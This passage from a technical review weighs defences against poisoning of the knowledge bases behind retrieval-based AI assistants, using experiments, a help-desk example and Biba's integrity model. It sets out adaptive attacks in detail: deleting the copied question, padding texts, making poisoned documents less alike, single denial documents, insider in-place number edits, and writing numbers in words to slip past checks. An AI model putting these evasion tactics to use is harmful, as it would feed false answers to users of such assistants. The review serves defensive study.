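Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to filters whose accepted or rejected region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They showed that an attacker can find a nearly cheapest accepted input without working out the whole boundary. With a convex rejected region, *D* features and a cost equal to the sum of the changes, one of their methods needs at most

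*L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D*

trials, where *L* is the number of halving steps needed along one direction. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers and *L* = 5, that is about 14,000.

Nelson and colleagues proved that if the size of the attacker's change is instead measured as straight-line distance, the number of trials needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features. With 1,024 features, finding a change at most twice the size of the smallest one that evades the filter takes more than 10^63 trials in the worst case. This does not make any particular filter safe, because the bound applies to the hardest filter in the family and to an attacker who insists on a near-minimal change. Both papers also assume that the filter stays fixed during the search and that the attacker can test almost any combination of features. Someone writing a support ticket has to find words that produce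 the desired embedding, which is harder.

### Choosing what to limit

A company can apply the same numerical limit to an account, a source, a topic or the whole store.

| Limit on | How an attacker gets round it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each account | Use more accounts | Prolific contributors |
| Each phone number or network address | Obtain more of them | People who share one |
| Each source | Use another source | Everyone who posts there |
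| Each topic | Submit slowly | Teams with much to add at once |
| The whole store | Stay within normal volume | Everyone |

Limits per account are the easiest to explain and work best where the company issues the accounts. They do little against an insider, who may normally submit ten pages in the first two days of a week. A limit per network address makes extra accounts less useful, but everyone in an office may share one address, and loosening the limit to accommodate them also helps attackers. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, raised its limit from two to eight relays (the computers that pass on traffic) per address in 2023. Maleki and colleagues calculated that this cut the cost of reaching a quarter of the directories for its hidden services by 8% to 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

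A limit per source lets the company restrict some sources more than others. It could accept at most fifty pages a day from a public forum and set no limit on the staff wiki. An attacker could not raise the forum's total by opening more accounts, but honest members would have to compete with the attacker for the fifty places.

Limits per topic work best against this attack, because documents meant to fill the top ten results for one question have to lie close to that question, whichever accounts submit them. If the company admitted only five new documents a week on each topic, an attacker would need two weeks to add ten, even with 200 accounts. But a legitimate product launch with forty pages would take eight weeks, and Pathak and Sharma's batch checks also mistook this kind of upload for an attack. The limit has to count documents across all shards together.

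A cap on total daily submissions to the store barely affects a small attack. At the company with 10,000 documents a day, 200 submissions are 2% of one day's volume. A cap tight enough to exclude them would also block legitimate submissions on busy days, and an attacker could use up the cap to keep corrections out.

### Hiding or delaying the verdict

In the blind-trial calculation, hiding the filter's verdict from the attacker makes no difference, because the 200 submissions still put about ten poisoned documents into the store. Feedback helps the attacker when it guides the choice of the next variant. If small rewordings of an accepted document pass half the time, finding the first accepted document takes 20 submissions on average and the other nine take 18 more, so the total falls from 200 to 38. One account could then finish in eight days instead of forty.

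An attacker needs fewer trials when the filter gives more detailed feedback. If a linear filter reports its score, the attacker can add or remove one word at a time and calculate that word's weight from the change, which takes about 1,000 trials for 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who learned only whether each message was blocked, needed a median of at least 9,000 trials to find a good message with lists of that size. A written reason can reveal as much as a score, but some reasons are safer to give than others. "The wording resembles an advertisement" shows an attacker what to rewrite. "This telephone number is not on the company's list" lets an employee correct a typing error but gives an attacker little help in getting a false number accepted.

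Delaying verdicts slows any search in which each trial depends on the result of the last. If every verdict arrives a week late, the ten-step halving search can no longer finish in two days. Even if the attacker tests several points at once, one account would need more than three weeks and twenty accounts would need two weeks. Extra accounts therefore only shorten this delay, whereas they entirely remove the delay caused by a daily quota. Pathak and Sharma's single-document gate returns its verdict immediately, but a batch check that holds documents back would also delay the verdict.

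How much these measures help against real attackers is uncertain. Nelson and colleagues list noisy or partly visible replies among the obstacles an attacker would face, but leave their effect to future research. An attacker may also be able to discover a filter's hidden verdict by planting a phrase in a submission and then asking the assistant about it.

Secrecy about rejections harms honest contributors. At the larger company, about 100 legitimate documents a day fail the filter, and their authors can't fix the problem without knowing what it is. Some will reword the page and try again, which looks like probing and could trigger the three-rejection rule. Silent rejection is worse, because the author believes the new password instructions are live while customers continue to receive the old ones. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each rejected document would need more than eight hours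 a day. The company could give reasons only to logged-in employees and tell outsiders nothing, but an attacker inside the company would then receive the most useful feedback.

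## Experiments on content filters against attackers who adapt

An attacker working by trial and error needs more attempts when the filter's miss rate is low, but the measured rate depends on the poisoned documents in the test. Several experiments from 2026 measured it first on standard poisoned documents and then on documents altered to get past the filter. The miss rate was often much higher on the altered documents, although some of the alterations also weakened the attack.

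### What the filters measure

Most content filters check fluency, unusual embeddings, similarity among documents, or influence on the answer. A fluency filter rejects a document if its perplexity is higher than that of, say, 99% of legitimate documents. An outlier filter rejects a document if its embedding falls far outside the region where those of legitimate documents lie. A similarity filter rejects groups of documents that are more alike than legitimate documents usually are. An influence filter has the language model answer the question from each document separately, then discards the documents whose answers contradict the most common one.

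Many of these filters run after a user asks a question and check only the retrieved documents, so Pathak and Sharma's limit on document-only filters doesn't apply to them. But they can delay answers. *CleanBase* reports that ReliabilityRAG, an influence filter, took 163 seconds per question on one graphics card, compared with 8 seconds for a system without it.

### Deleting the question from the poisoned text

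In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted only the opening target question from each of the texts published with PoisonedRAG. They compared how seven published filters handled the original and shortened texts in a store of about 24,000 documents. The retriever still placed 93% of the shortened texts in the top ten for their target question.

One of the filters Kumar and Sahaym tested was their own re-implementation of RAGuard, a defence that Cheng and colleagues published in 2025. RAGuard splits each retrieved document in half and compares the perplexity of the halves. It also measures how close the document is to the question. It removes a document if any of its three tests gives a result in the outer 2.5% of the range for legitimate documents. Several projects share the RAGuard name. Kumar and Sahaym did not test RAGuard-ZKIP, a separate defence from July 2026 that checks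 the language model's output rather than individual documents.

The table gives each filter's miss rate, with its false-positive rate in brackets.

| Filter | Question included | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (fluency) | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| DRS (outlying embeddings) | 85.4% (15.4%) | 93.0% (16.4%) |
| RAGuard (fluency and closeness to the question) | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) |
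| TrustRAG, first stage (similarity) | 0% (14.9%) | 7.0% (15.3%) |
| RAGDefender (similarity) | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17.2% (11.7%) |
| Duplicate filter (similarity) | 67.8% (0.5%) | 98.9% (0.9%) |
| ReliabilityRAG (influence) | 93.5% (45.8%) | 86.6% (38.8%) |
| Exact match with the question | 0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) |

The last row is a baseline that mainly checks whether a document contains the user's question word for word. It beat every published filter on the original texts, so a filter with a low miss rate on those texts may only be detecting the copied question rather than false content.

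The perplexity filter missed every poisoned text in both versions because a language model wrote the texts and they read naturally. ReliabilityRAG removed a larger share of the legitimate documents than of the poisoned ones, probably because PoisonedRAG inserts five texts that support the same false answer, and these can form the largest group of documents that agree.

The duplicate filter removes only near-identical documents, and it missed almost all the poisoned texts once they no longer contained the shared question. TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost much less effectiveness, because five texts about one question remain alike even without it. But a filter with a high removal rate can still leave no documents to use. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on the top five results for each of 100 questions, it removed every document for 84 of them. In most of those cases all five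 results were poisoned, so there was no legitimate document to keep.

Deleting the question also makes poisoned texts less likely to be retrieved, and this effect grows with competition from good documents. With another retriever and the legitimate results published with PoisonedRAG, the average number of poisoned texts in the top five fell from 4.79 to 2.40. The drop would probably be smaller at a help desk with a few thousand pages and only one about the product in question.

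### Ranking and deciding

The title *Ranking Is Not Deciding* refers to two ways of scoring a filter. AUC measures only how well a filter ranks documents by suspicion, while the miss rate depends on the threshold the operator uses. Suppose the help desk's filter rejects documents that score above 0.5. If every legitimate page scores below 0.3 and an attacker rewords ten poisoned pages until they score 0.4, the AUC is a perfect 1, but the filter accepts all ten poisoned pages.

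Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter that learned to treat short documents as suspicious, because the poisoned texts in their medical collection were much shorter than the legitimate ones. When they padded the poisoned texts to a normal length with shuffled words, the AUC fell only from 1.00 to 0.95, but the miss rate at the filter's own threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%. With the threshold reset to give a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter would have missed 32.1% of the padded texts.

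This collapse depended partly on the type of model, since a tree-based model with the same inputs missed none of the padded texts. The published filters were also vulnerable. The same padding raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage from 0% to 82.7%. RAGuard caught every text padded with shuffled words, because they made the text read strangely, but it missed 51.9% of texts padded with ordinary medical prose, the kind of padding a real attacker would use.

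Deleting the question caused a different kind of failure in RAGuard. Its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.76, which means the ranking itself got worse. Resetting the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% would still leave a miss rate of 79.6%. An operator can't tell from an increase in misses alone whether a new threshold would help, and would also need to measure the AUC on a fresh set of poisoned documents.

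Published tests often don't provide enough information to judge how well a filter works against attackers who adapt. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used poisoned texts containing the target question. Five others used texts with another obvious mark, such as unusual length or a passage repeated up to ten times. In one of those five, word count alone separated poisoned from legitimate documents with an AUC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold they used.

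Their own numbers are approximate. The main comparison used 40 questions per collection, one retriever with no reranker, and their own rewritten versions of the filters. In an early draft, the outlier filter DRS blocked 94.5% of legitimate medical documents. They traced this to calibrating it on 199 documents when each embedding had 384 numbers. With the recommended number of documents, the rate fell to 3.5%. A company that calibrates such a filter on a small sample could make the same mistake.

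Kumar and Sahaym also let an attacker learn from trials, but only against their own filter. The attacker started with texts of normal length that contained no copied question, then replaced words one at a time. After each trial, the attacker learned only whether the document had reached the language model. With up to 500 trials per document, 97.7% got past the filter, compared with 3.0% of the unaltered texts. The experiment did not limit how often the attacker could submit documents. With a limit of five submissions a day, 500 trials would take one account 100 days.

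### Making poisoned documents less alike

TrustRAG and RAGDefender performed best when the question was deleted because they look for groups of similar documents, so an attacker has to make the documents less alike to evade such a filter. *CleanBase* tests this tactic against its own filter, which checks a whole knowledge base before use and removes any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. A link counts only if its strength is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

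The experiments used two adapted versions of PoisonedRAG. In the black-box test, the attacker knew how the filter worked but not its settings, and had GPT-4o-mini reword the documents to be as different from one another as possible. In the white-box test, the attacker knew everything, including the embedding model, and adjusted each document to stay close to the question while moving away from the others. Another language model judged whether the final answer matched the attacker's. The table shows averages over six collections.

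| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, original documents | 5.7% | 34.2% |
| Miss rate, adapted documents | 20.3% | 96.1% |
| False-positive rate, adapted attack | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Attack success without the filter, original documents | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Attack success without the filter, adapted documents | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Attack success with the filter, adapted documents | 20.0% | 37.3% |

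The filter cut the success of the adapted black-box attack from 46.8% to 20.0%, but it cut the white-box attack's success by only 1.4 percentage points. However, the white-box attacker had already lost about ten points by making the documents less alike. On Natural Questions, this change reduced success much more, from 90% to 60%. A filter that catches almost nothing can therefore still weaken an attack if the attacker knows about the filter and tries to evade it.

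An attacker can also insert fewer documents. Two documents can't form a group of three, so the filter removes them only if they happen to resemble a third document. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, using two documents lowered the success rate of the black-box attack from 42% to 29%.

The filter's miss rate also depends on its embedding model. With the default model, the filter missed 9.6% of the original PoisonedRAG documents on Natural Questions, but with two other common models it missed 41.6% and 92.6%. An operator who changed models could lose most of the protection even if attackers did not adapt.

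A false-positive rate of 1.8% on Natural Questions means wrongly removing about 48,000 of its 2.7 million documents. *CleanBase* argues that this does little harm because other documents contain the same information, and its tests on ordinary questions support that. But the filter removes whole groups of similar documents, so it may also remove the near-copies that could replace a lost page. At the help desk, the filter might delete all forty pages about a newly launched product.

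### What one document can do

An attack that uses a single document gives a similarity filter no group of similar documents to detect. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested such an attack with a text of at most 100 words. The text states the false answer, then presents the correct answer as a mistake and explains why people supposedly made it. At the help desk, it might say that older pages list a certain number for account recovery, but that the company retired that number in March. Honest updates often take the same form, so it is hard for a filter to reject the text.

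The attacker knows only the question, the correct answer and the desired false answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three collections, choosing questions the system answered correctly before the attack. The retriever supplied five documents per question. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the reply contained the exact text of the false answer, so a reply that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would also count.

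Removing the denial and keeping only the false claim lowered the attack's success rate by 17 percentage points on average across four models. On GPT-5.5, however, a rival single-document attack that presents the false answer as a recent update was stronger, succeeding on 69% to 91% of questions, compared with 31% to 44% for the denial text.

All five defences act after the poisoned document has entered the store. Only TrustRAG filters passages, while the others change the question, the instructions or the way the model combines its sources. The figures below summarise 18 combinations of six models and three collections.

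| Defence | What it does | Mean attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% | 48–94% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before retrieval | 67% | 37–95% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model check passages against its own knowledge | 47% | 8–86% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of passages | 47% | 18–92% |
| TrustRAG | Removes passages that look inconsistent | 44% | 24–73% |
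| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages, then votes | 18% | 3–42% |

RobustRAG's low average is partly due to the attack, since one poisoned document among five is easy to outvote. Ten poisoned documents that filled all ten retrieval places would win the vote. Attack success also doesn't measure how often a defence spoils a correct answer, which voting could do when only one retrieved page contains the right number.

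AstuteRAG's results varied most with the model. It held the attack's success rate to 8% on GPT-5.2, but the rate was between 75% and 86% on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The test questions concerned public facts that a large model may have learned in training. A model is unlikely to have learned a help desk's internal telephone number, so it would have nothing to check the retrieved passage against, and the attack would probably succeed more than 8% of the time.

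Zhurekbay and colleagues also put the target question at the start of each poisoned document. An exact-match check would probably catch these documents. An attacker who expected the check could delete the question, but the document would then be less likely to be retrieved. This matters more when there is only one poisoned document.

### What defence studies leave unmeasured

The three experiments count different events as success, from passing a filter to changing the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem across the field in *Protection Is Not One Event*, which reviews 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and sorts them by the event each paper's main measurement records.

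The largest group of papers (47) measured whether the system resisted manipulation or traced its answers to the right sources. Another 26 measured whether it blocked access to restricted documents, and 21 measured whether it leaked protected content or let an attacker reconstruct it. The rest dealt with detecting the use of a document collection (18) or measured privacy indirectly (6). Papers in several of these groups report an "attack success rate", so a low value can mean that few answers were wrong or that few private facts leaked.

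Most studies gave attackers little chance to learn. In 51 papers the attacker could send only one query, and in 25 none. Only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adjust to the replies. The papers on manipulation used more demanding tests than the rest, and Liu and colleagues had little concern about how 51% of them tested adaptive attacks. But in almost all 118 papers, researchers tested their own defence, and 108 papers reported an improvement.

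Even a demanding test fixes the attacker's knowledge and number of trials in advance, so it can measure error rates under those conditions but not how often real attackers meet them. Some conditions are much easier to meet than others. Deleting a copied question takes no knowledge of the filter and no trials, so an operator should expect it from anyone, and RAGuard's 76.3% is a safer planning figure than its 19.1%. To reach the 96.1% miss rate against CleanBase, an attacker must know the embedding model and be able to optimise texts against it. An insider who helped to set up the filter might meet both requirements, but a customer sending tickets probably wouldn't.

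A defender can influence the number of trials through rate limits and by watching for probing. Liu and colleagues describe poisoning defences that act at admission, at retrieval and while the model writes its answer, but no experiment that combines a content filter with a rate limit or a probing monitor. One may exist elsewhere, since they estimate that their search missed about 27 eligible studies. The filter experiments by Kumar and Sahaym, by Zhurekbay and colleagues, and in the CleanBase paper do not test the combination either. It is therefore unknown how far a limit of five submissions a day, or an alarm after the first few dozen trials, would have reduced the 97.7% that got past Kumar and Sahaym's filter.

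## Experiments on controlling who may add or change documents

A rule about who may write to the knowledge base works equally well however skilfully an attacker words a document, but it fails when the attacker has permission to write. The results of experiments on such rules therefore have to be read separately for each type of attacker, and those for insiders matter most.

### Roles, signatures, trust levels and scoping

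Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the write permissions their work requires. At the help desk, support agents might edit product pages, while only the six members of the security team can edit the account-recovery pages. The crawler could add pages only to its own section. Only the ingestion software should be able to write to the index, because anyone who writes to it directly bypasses every check at ingestion.

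If write roles cut the number of employees who can edit the account-recovery pages from 200 to six, an attacker has only six useful accounts to steal. But a support agent can still write a false recovery number on a product page, and the retriever may rank that page highly for a question about recovery. Write roles therefore protect answers fully only if the company also decides which sections the retriever may use for which questions. Software flaws can also undermine the roles. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (Trail of Bits, 2024) reports four problems in an open-source RAG chatbot that could lead to poisoned output, inaccurate ingestion or denial of service.

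Signatures let the ingestion software check where a document came from. The author's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the document, then uses the author's private key to turn the hash into a signature. The ingestion software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and confirms that the key belongs to an approved author. It rejects the document if any of these steps fails.

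A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key approved the exact text, but the text may still be false. Security also depends on where the company keeps the keys. If the wiki server automatically signs every page an employee saves, anyone who steals the employee's password can also get pages signed. A key on a separate physical device is harder to steal.

Trust levels affect ranking instead of entry. The company gives each source a number between 0 and 1, and the retriever combines it with similarity to the question. One simple way to do this is

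*score = similarity × trust^α*

where *α* sets how much trust counts. Suppose the security team's page has a similarity of 0.80 and a trust of 1, and a poisoned ticket has a similarity of 0.90 and a trust of 0.5. With *α* = 0, trust has no effect and the ticket wins. With *α* = 0.1 the ticket still wins, by 0.84 to 0.80, and with *α* = 1 it loses by 0.45 to 0.80. A high *α* also pushes down the honest ticket that has the only correct description of a new fault.

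Trust weights help less when poisoned documents fill most of the top results. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines a check at ingestion, a retrieval check that includes a provenance weight, and a check while the model writes its answer. The retrieval and answer checks recover the correct answer only while poisoned documents are a minority of the top results, and Pathak and Sharma's coordinated attack filled all ten.

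The company can also limit an uploaded document to its uploader's group. Ingestion attaches the group's name to every chunk of the document. When an employee asks a question, the system searches only the chunks from that employee's group and from the shared company pages. The system has to apply this restriction before it ranks the chunks. If it removed other groups' chunks after ranking, ten poisoned documents from another group could take all ten places and leave no chunks to answer the question.

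In a company of 2,000 people divided into groups of fifty, scoping cuts the number of people one malicious upload can reach from 2,000 to fifty. It does much less for a customer-facing help desk, because the support team's pages have to reach every customer. Useful documents also need a way to move from a group's section to the shared one, so the shared section's protection depends on whoever approves the move. Some organisations require two people to approve it.

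### Biba's integrity model

The rule that less trusted parties must not write to more trusted data comes from Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security had concentrated on secrecy, meaning who may read what. Biba gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes, which many unimportant programs can safely read but very few people should be able to change, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba gave data a separate integrity level based on the damage that sabotage would cause.

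In his strict integrity policy, *il(s)* is the integrity level of a program *s* acting for some user, and *il(o)* is the level of a file *o*. There are two rules for files:

- *s* may modify *o* only if *il(o) ≤ il(s)*.
- *s* may read *o* only if *il(s) ≤ il(o)*.

The write rule stops a program from damaging more trusted files directly. The read rule stops indirect damage, in which a trusted program picks up false information and passes it on. Biba proved this by following a chain of programs, each of which reads one file and writes the next. The read rule requires a program's level to be no higher than that of the file it reads, and the write rule requires the file it changes to have a level no higher than the program's. The level therefore never rises along the chain, however long it is.

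At the help desk, tickets might have the lowest level, the wiki a middle level, and the account-recovery pages the highest. The strict policy would then bar a support agent who edits the wiki from reading tickets, which makes the job impossible. Biba also described looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, the agent could open a ticket but would then drop to the ticket's level and could no longer edit the wiki. Biba acknowledged that a program could lose access to files it needed in this way. His ring policy keeps the write rule but allows reading at any level, so the agent has to judge what is safe to copy from a ticket to a wiki page. An ordinary wiki with edit permissions works much like this.

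A RAG assistant has the same problem as the support agent, since it reads material at every level and writes one answer. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes poisoning a problem of controlling information flow. It found that language models can detect a contradiction in the retrieved passages and still act on the poisoned claim. Across five datasets, its system reduced attack success by 92.4% relative to an undefended one, which would take a success rate of 50% down to 3.8%.

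None of Biba's policies stops a security team member from putting a false number on an account-recovery page, because that person has the right level. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes on Biba, explains that this is harder to prevent than a leak because a person has to read a secret to leak it, but can introduce false information without reading anything. The system therefore has to place some trust in its writers. Biba wrote that his strict policy protects data only if the levels are assigned properly. He also thought that a person trusted not to disclose information was unlikely to change it maliciously. The "internal threats" in his report are faults inside a program, which he left to program verification.

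In his analysis of access lists, Biba found that anyone who could modify the folder above a file on the system he studied could also grant themselves access to the file. When a company counts who can edit its account-recovery pages, it should therefore include everyone who can change the permissions.

### How RAGShield checks a document

In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) combined signatures and trust levels with content checks and tested the combination against insiders. The April version of the paper concerns assistants that answer the US public's questions about taxes and benefits. It treats the knowledge base as a supply chain in which every document needs a verifiable origin.

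A provenance layer first checks each new document's hash and signature, and blocks unsigned and forged documents. It also looks for text that human readers can't see but a program that loads documents might pick up. A retrieval layer then gives trusted sources more weight in the ranking.

The next layer contains the checks meant to catch insiders. A contradiction check looks for new documents that conflict with authoritative ones, such as a page claiming that the home-office tax deduction no longer requires documents. A corroboration check looks for support from other sources, and a magnitude check looks for numbers that deviate from existing ones. Two further layers add source citations to the answer and keep an audit trail.

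On the help desk's wiki, the contradiction check could catch a false recovery number if an authoritative page already gave the right one. It would also flag the first correct page after the number changed. There may not yet be anything to contradict or corroborate a page about a new product.

### Results by attacker

Patil tested the April version on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table shows the percentage of those questions on which the attack succeeded.

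| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Forger of signatures | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden text | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive insider | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Signatures stopped only the attackers who lacked a valid key. The adaptive insider knew about RAGShield and planted fake documents to corroborate the false one. According to Patil, the contradiction check still caught this attack because the false document disagreed with authoritative sources, no matter how many planted documents agreed with it.

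The content checks alone scored as well as the full system against all five attackers, so the experiment gives no evidence that signatures or trust weights add protection to the content checks. They may well help against an attacker who can evade those checks, but no attacker in the table did.

The signatures were also simulated, so the experiment shows what correct signature checking would do if every honest document had a signature and nobody lost a key. Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system, although the Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register. A company that starts rejecting unsigned documents before its own authors can sign them would mostly reject honest documents.

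RobustRAG and RAGDefender, the defences Patil compared with RAGShield, were also simulated. Patil concludes that RAGShield outperformed both on insider and adaptive attacks, but the results support this only for RAGDefender, which had attack success rates of 7.5% and 11.0%. RobustRAG matched RAGShield at 0.0% on both attacks.

The attacks were also weak without any defense. The insider's attack succeeded on 8% of the 200 questions, or sixteen, whereas PoisonedRAG changed 97 answers in 100 on the same dataset, though with a far larger store. Patil gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1.9% for the attack success rate against the full system, but this counts all 200 questions, including the 184 on which the insider's attack would have failed anyway. The same formula applied only to the sixteen successful cases gives an interval of 0% to about 19%, so the data are consistent with a system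 that misses nearly one in five of the insider attacks that would otherwise work.

The content checks also rely on the documents already in the store being sound. When Patil poisoned 5% of them before switching RAGShield on, attack success was 5.7%, and at 10% it was 12.9%. A company that adds such checks to an existing wiki would first have to audit its contents.

### When some poisoned documents get through

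The April version also states a bound for provenance checks. If the check stops a poisoned document with probability *p*, the attack's success rate should be at most *(1 − p)* times what it is without the check. With *p* = 0.9, an attack that normally succeeds half the time should succeed at most 5% of the time.

This holds if each attack depends on one document. It can fail when an attacker submits several documents and needs only some of them. Suppose ten documents each have an independent 10% chance of getting past the check, and a single survivor does as much damage as all ten. The chance that at least one survives is

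*1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65*

so the attack keeps about 65% of its original success rate, when the bound allows 10%. If the attacker needs five survivors, ten submissions almost never suffice (the chance is about 0.2%), but eighty submissions give a 91% chance. The check then needs help from a limit on submissions.

However, signature checks don't usually let documents through independently. An attacker's documents all pass if the attacker has a valid key and all fail otherwise. Because the whole set passes or fails together, the bound is correct if *p* is the chance that an attacker has no key. For a known insider, *p* is 0 and the bound provides no guarantee, which agrees with the 8% and 11% in the table.

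### Edits to documents already in the store

Patil then designed an attack to find the system's limits, in which an insider replaced twenty existing documents with copies that each had one number changed, such as 1788 to 1789. The full system did not detect the changes, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The content checks examine new documents, and the system treated the replacements as part of the original store. The average similarity between the original and edited embeddings was 0.9964, so an embedding filter could barely distinguish them.

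An in-place edit also helps the insider by removing the correct page and taking its place in the ranking, whereas a new false page has to compete with the correct one for retrieval. At the help desk, changing one digit of the number on the official account-recovery page would leave no correct page to retrieve unless the correct number also appeared elsewhere.

Patil suggests hash pinning, fresh approval of every change, and periodic checks against authoritative sources. To pin a document, the company records the document's hash on approval and stores it where wiki editors can't change it. The ingestion software later recomputes the hash and compares the two. If anyone has altered even a digit, the hashes differ, and the new version stays out of the search results until someone approves it.

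The pin shows only that a document has changed. A reviewer has to judge whether the change is honest, and that reviewer must be someone other than the editor if the pin is to stop an insider. The reviewer should also see the old and new versions side by side, because a single changed digit is easy to miss in a long page. An attacker with direct access to the index could alter the stored chunks without changing the source page, so the company would need to pin the chunks as well.

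The hashes take almost no time to compute, but reviewing the edits can take many hours. If a wiki has 10,000 pages and employees edit 2% of them each day, there are 200 edits to review. At five minutes each, they take more than sixteen hours, or two people's full working days. A reviewer tired from checking routine edits may also approve the one bad edit. While an edit waits, the assistant has to use the old version or leave the page out, and either choice can harm customers if the edit corrects an error.

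A company could pin only the pages where a small change does the most damage, such as those with telephone numbers, bank details and refund limits. If there are a hundred such pages and employees edit each one four times a year, the reviews take about 33 hours a year. An insider could still put the false number on an unpinned page, where it would compete with the correct one. Trust weights that favour pinned pages would make that harder.

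### Patil's revised version

Patil later rewrote the paper as *RAGShield: Detecting Numerical Claim Manipulation in Government RAG Systems*. The new version keeps the signature layer but focuses on insiders who change numbers.

It starts from the observation that such changes barely alter a passage's embedding. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the cosine similarity between the two passages was 0.9998. Across 174 pairs of original and altered passages, detection thresholds of 0.05 and 0.08 detected none of the alterations with either of two embedding models.

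Patil also offers a proof that this applies to any embedding model that averages over a document's tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. The proof assumes that changing a number alters only the representations of that number's tokens. In a transformer, the usual design for these models, each token's representation also depends on the surrounding text, so one change can shift all of them. The measurements support Patil's conclusion for the models tested, but the proof doesn't establish it for every model that averages over tokens.

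The revised system compares the numbers directly instead of using embeddings. It uses text patterns to find amounts and percentages, and links each one to what it describes, such as the standard deduction for a single filer. It then looks up the same item in a registry built from other documents, and marks the value as suspicious if it disagrees with even one other source. A calendar of expected updates helps distinguish a new tax year's figures from tampering, though Patil tested this part on only eight cases.

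On 2,742 passages from real tax publications, the system blocked all 430 attacks, including in-place edits, while a filter that used only embeddings let 81.6% of them through. These figures aren't comparable with those in the April version because Patil now counts every attack that a defence fails to block as a success, which makes the undefended rate 100%.

The new result also gives little evidence of a defence against the earlier in-place attack, which altered passages from Natural Questions. The new system found no numerical claims to check in a sample of 100 passages from that dataset. Patil reports a false-positive rate of 0% on those passages, but the system never compared any values in them, so the test can't show how often it would reject an honest change.

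Attackers who know how the system works can get around it. Patil tried seven ways of disguising a number, and 43 of 139 attempts succeeded. Writing the number in words, giving it as a percentage of last year's figure, or shortening it (as in "$15.5K") worked every time. These formats may also make it harder for the language model to repeat the false value, but Patil did not measure this. In a separate test with three correct sources in the registry, the system detected 83.3% of altered values, well below the 99.5% minimum given by a formula in the paper. With all three sources poisoned, detection fell to 45.8%.

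The help desk could adopt the idea but not the existing system, because Patil's patterns treat telephone numbers as irrelevant. The company would have to write its own patterns and maintain a list of approved numbers. If the same insider can edit that list, checking numbers against it offers no protection.

### Official guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* names insiders as one source of poisoned data. It recommends fine-grained access controls, partitions between groups of users, data only from trusted and verified sources, and unalterable logs of retrievals. The access controls are mainly meant to keep people from reading other groups' data, and the document doesn't mention rate limits. Going by their titles, none of its eight references tests whether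 the recommended controls reduce poisoning, and several describe attacks.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls for information systems. In the April version, Patil matched RAGShield's layers to fifteen of these controls, pairing the fresh approval of edits with change control, for example. The revised version keeps three. Such a match helps an agency show that it has addressed a requirement, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the control stops. Patil also cites a 2025 NIST concept paper on control overlays, which adapt controls from the catalogue to AI systems. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, draws on incidents and demonstrations, so it offers more evidence about how attacks happen than about how well write controls work.

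OWASP AI Exchange's guide *2. Input threats* recommends a rate limit for each user, another for all users together, and an entry in the security log whenever someone exceeds a limit. According to the guide, rate limits slow attacks and give defenders time to respond. It calculates that an attack needing 10,000 interactions would take about 167 hours at one interaction a minute.

These limits apply to questions put to a model, and the guide's calculation doesn't hold for an insider with ten finished documents, who could add them all in ten minutes at the same rate. The guide's advice on AI agents that store notes for later use is more useful against insiders. It recommends recording the source, the writer's identity, the time and a hash of the content. Keeping the same record for every wiki edit would give the help desk the hashes it needs for pinning and show which account made each change.

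## Experiments on delaying and withdrawing new documents

Because checking a new document takes time, the company has to choose between delaying it and letting the assistant use it unchecked.

The delay matters most where information changes quickly. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zhu, 2025) describes a knowledge base designed for news feeds, social media, sensors and financial markets, where content goes stale between periodic rebuilds of the index. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) gives examples from inside companies, such as incident dashboards that change every minute. Holding back an update can also cause errors. In an idealised test in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents overrode correct answers on 16 of 66 questions for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for Claude. Preferring the most recent document removed all these errors, but that only works if the current document is already searchable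 and correctly dated.

### A deadline for unchecked documents

In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise that shows new documents at once but hides them at a deadline unless they have passed the check. Each document has one of four main states:

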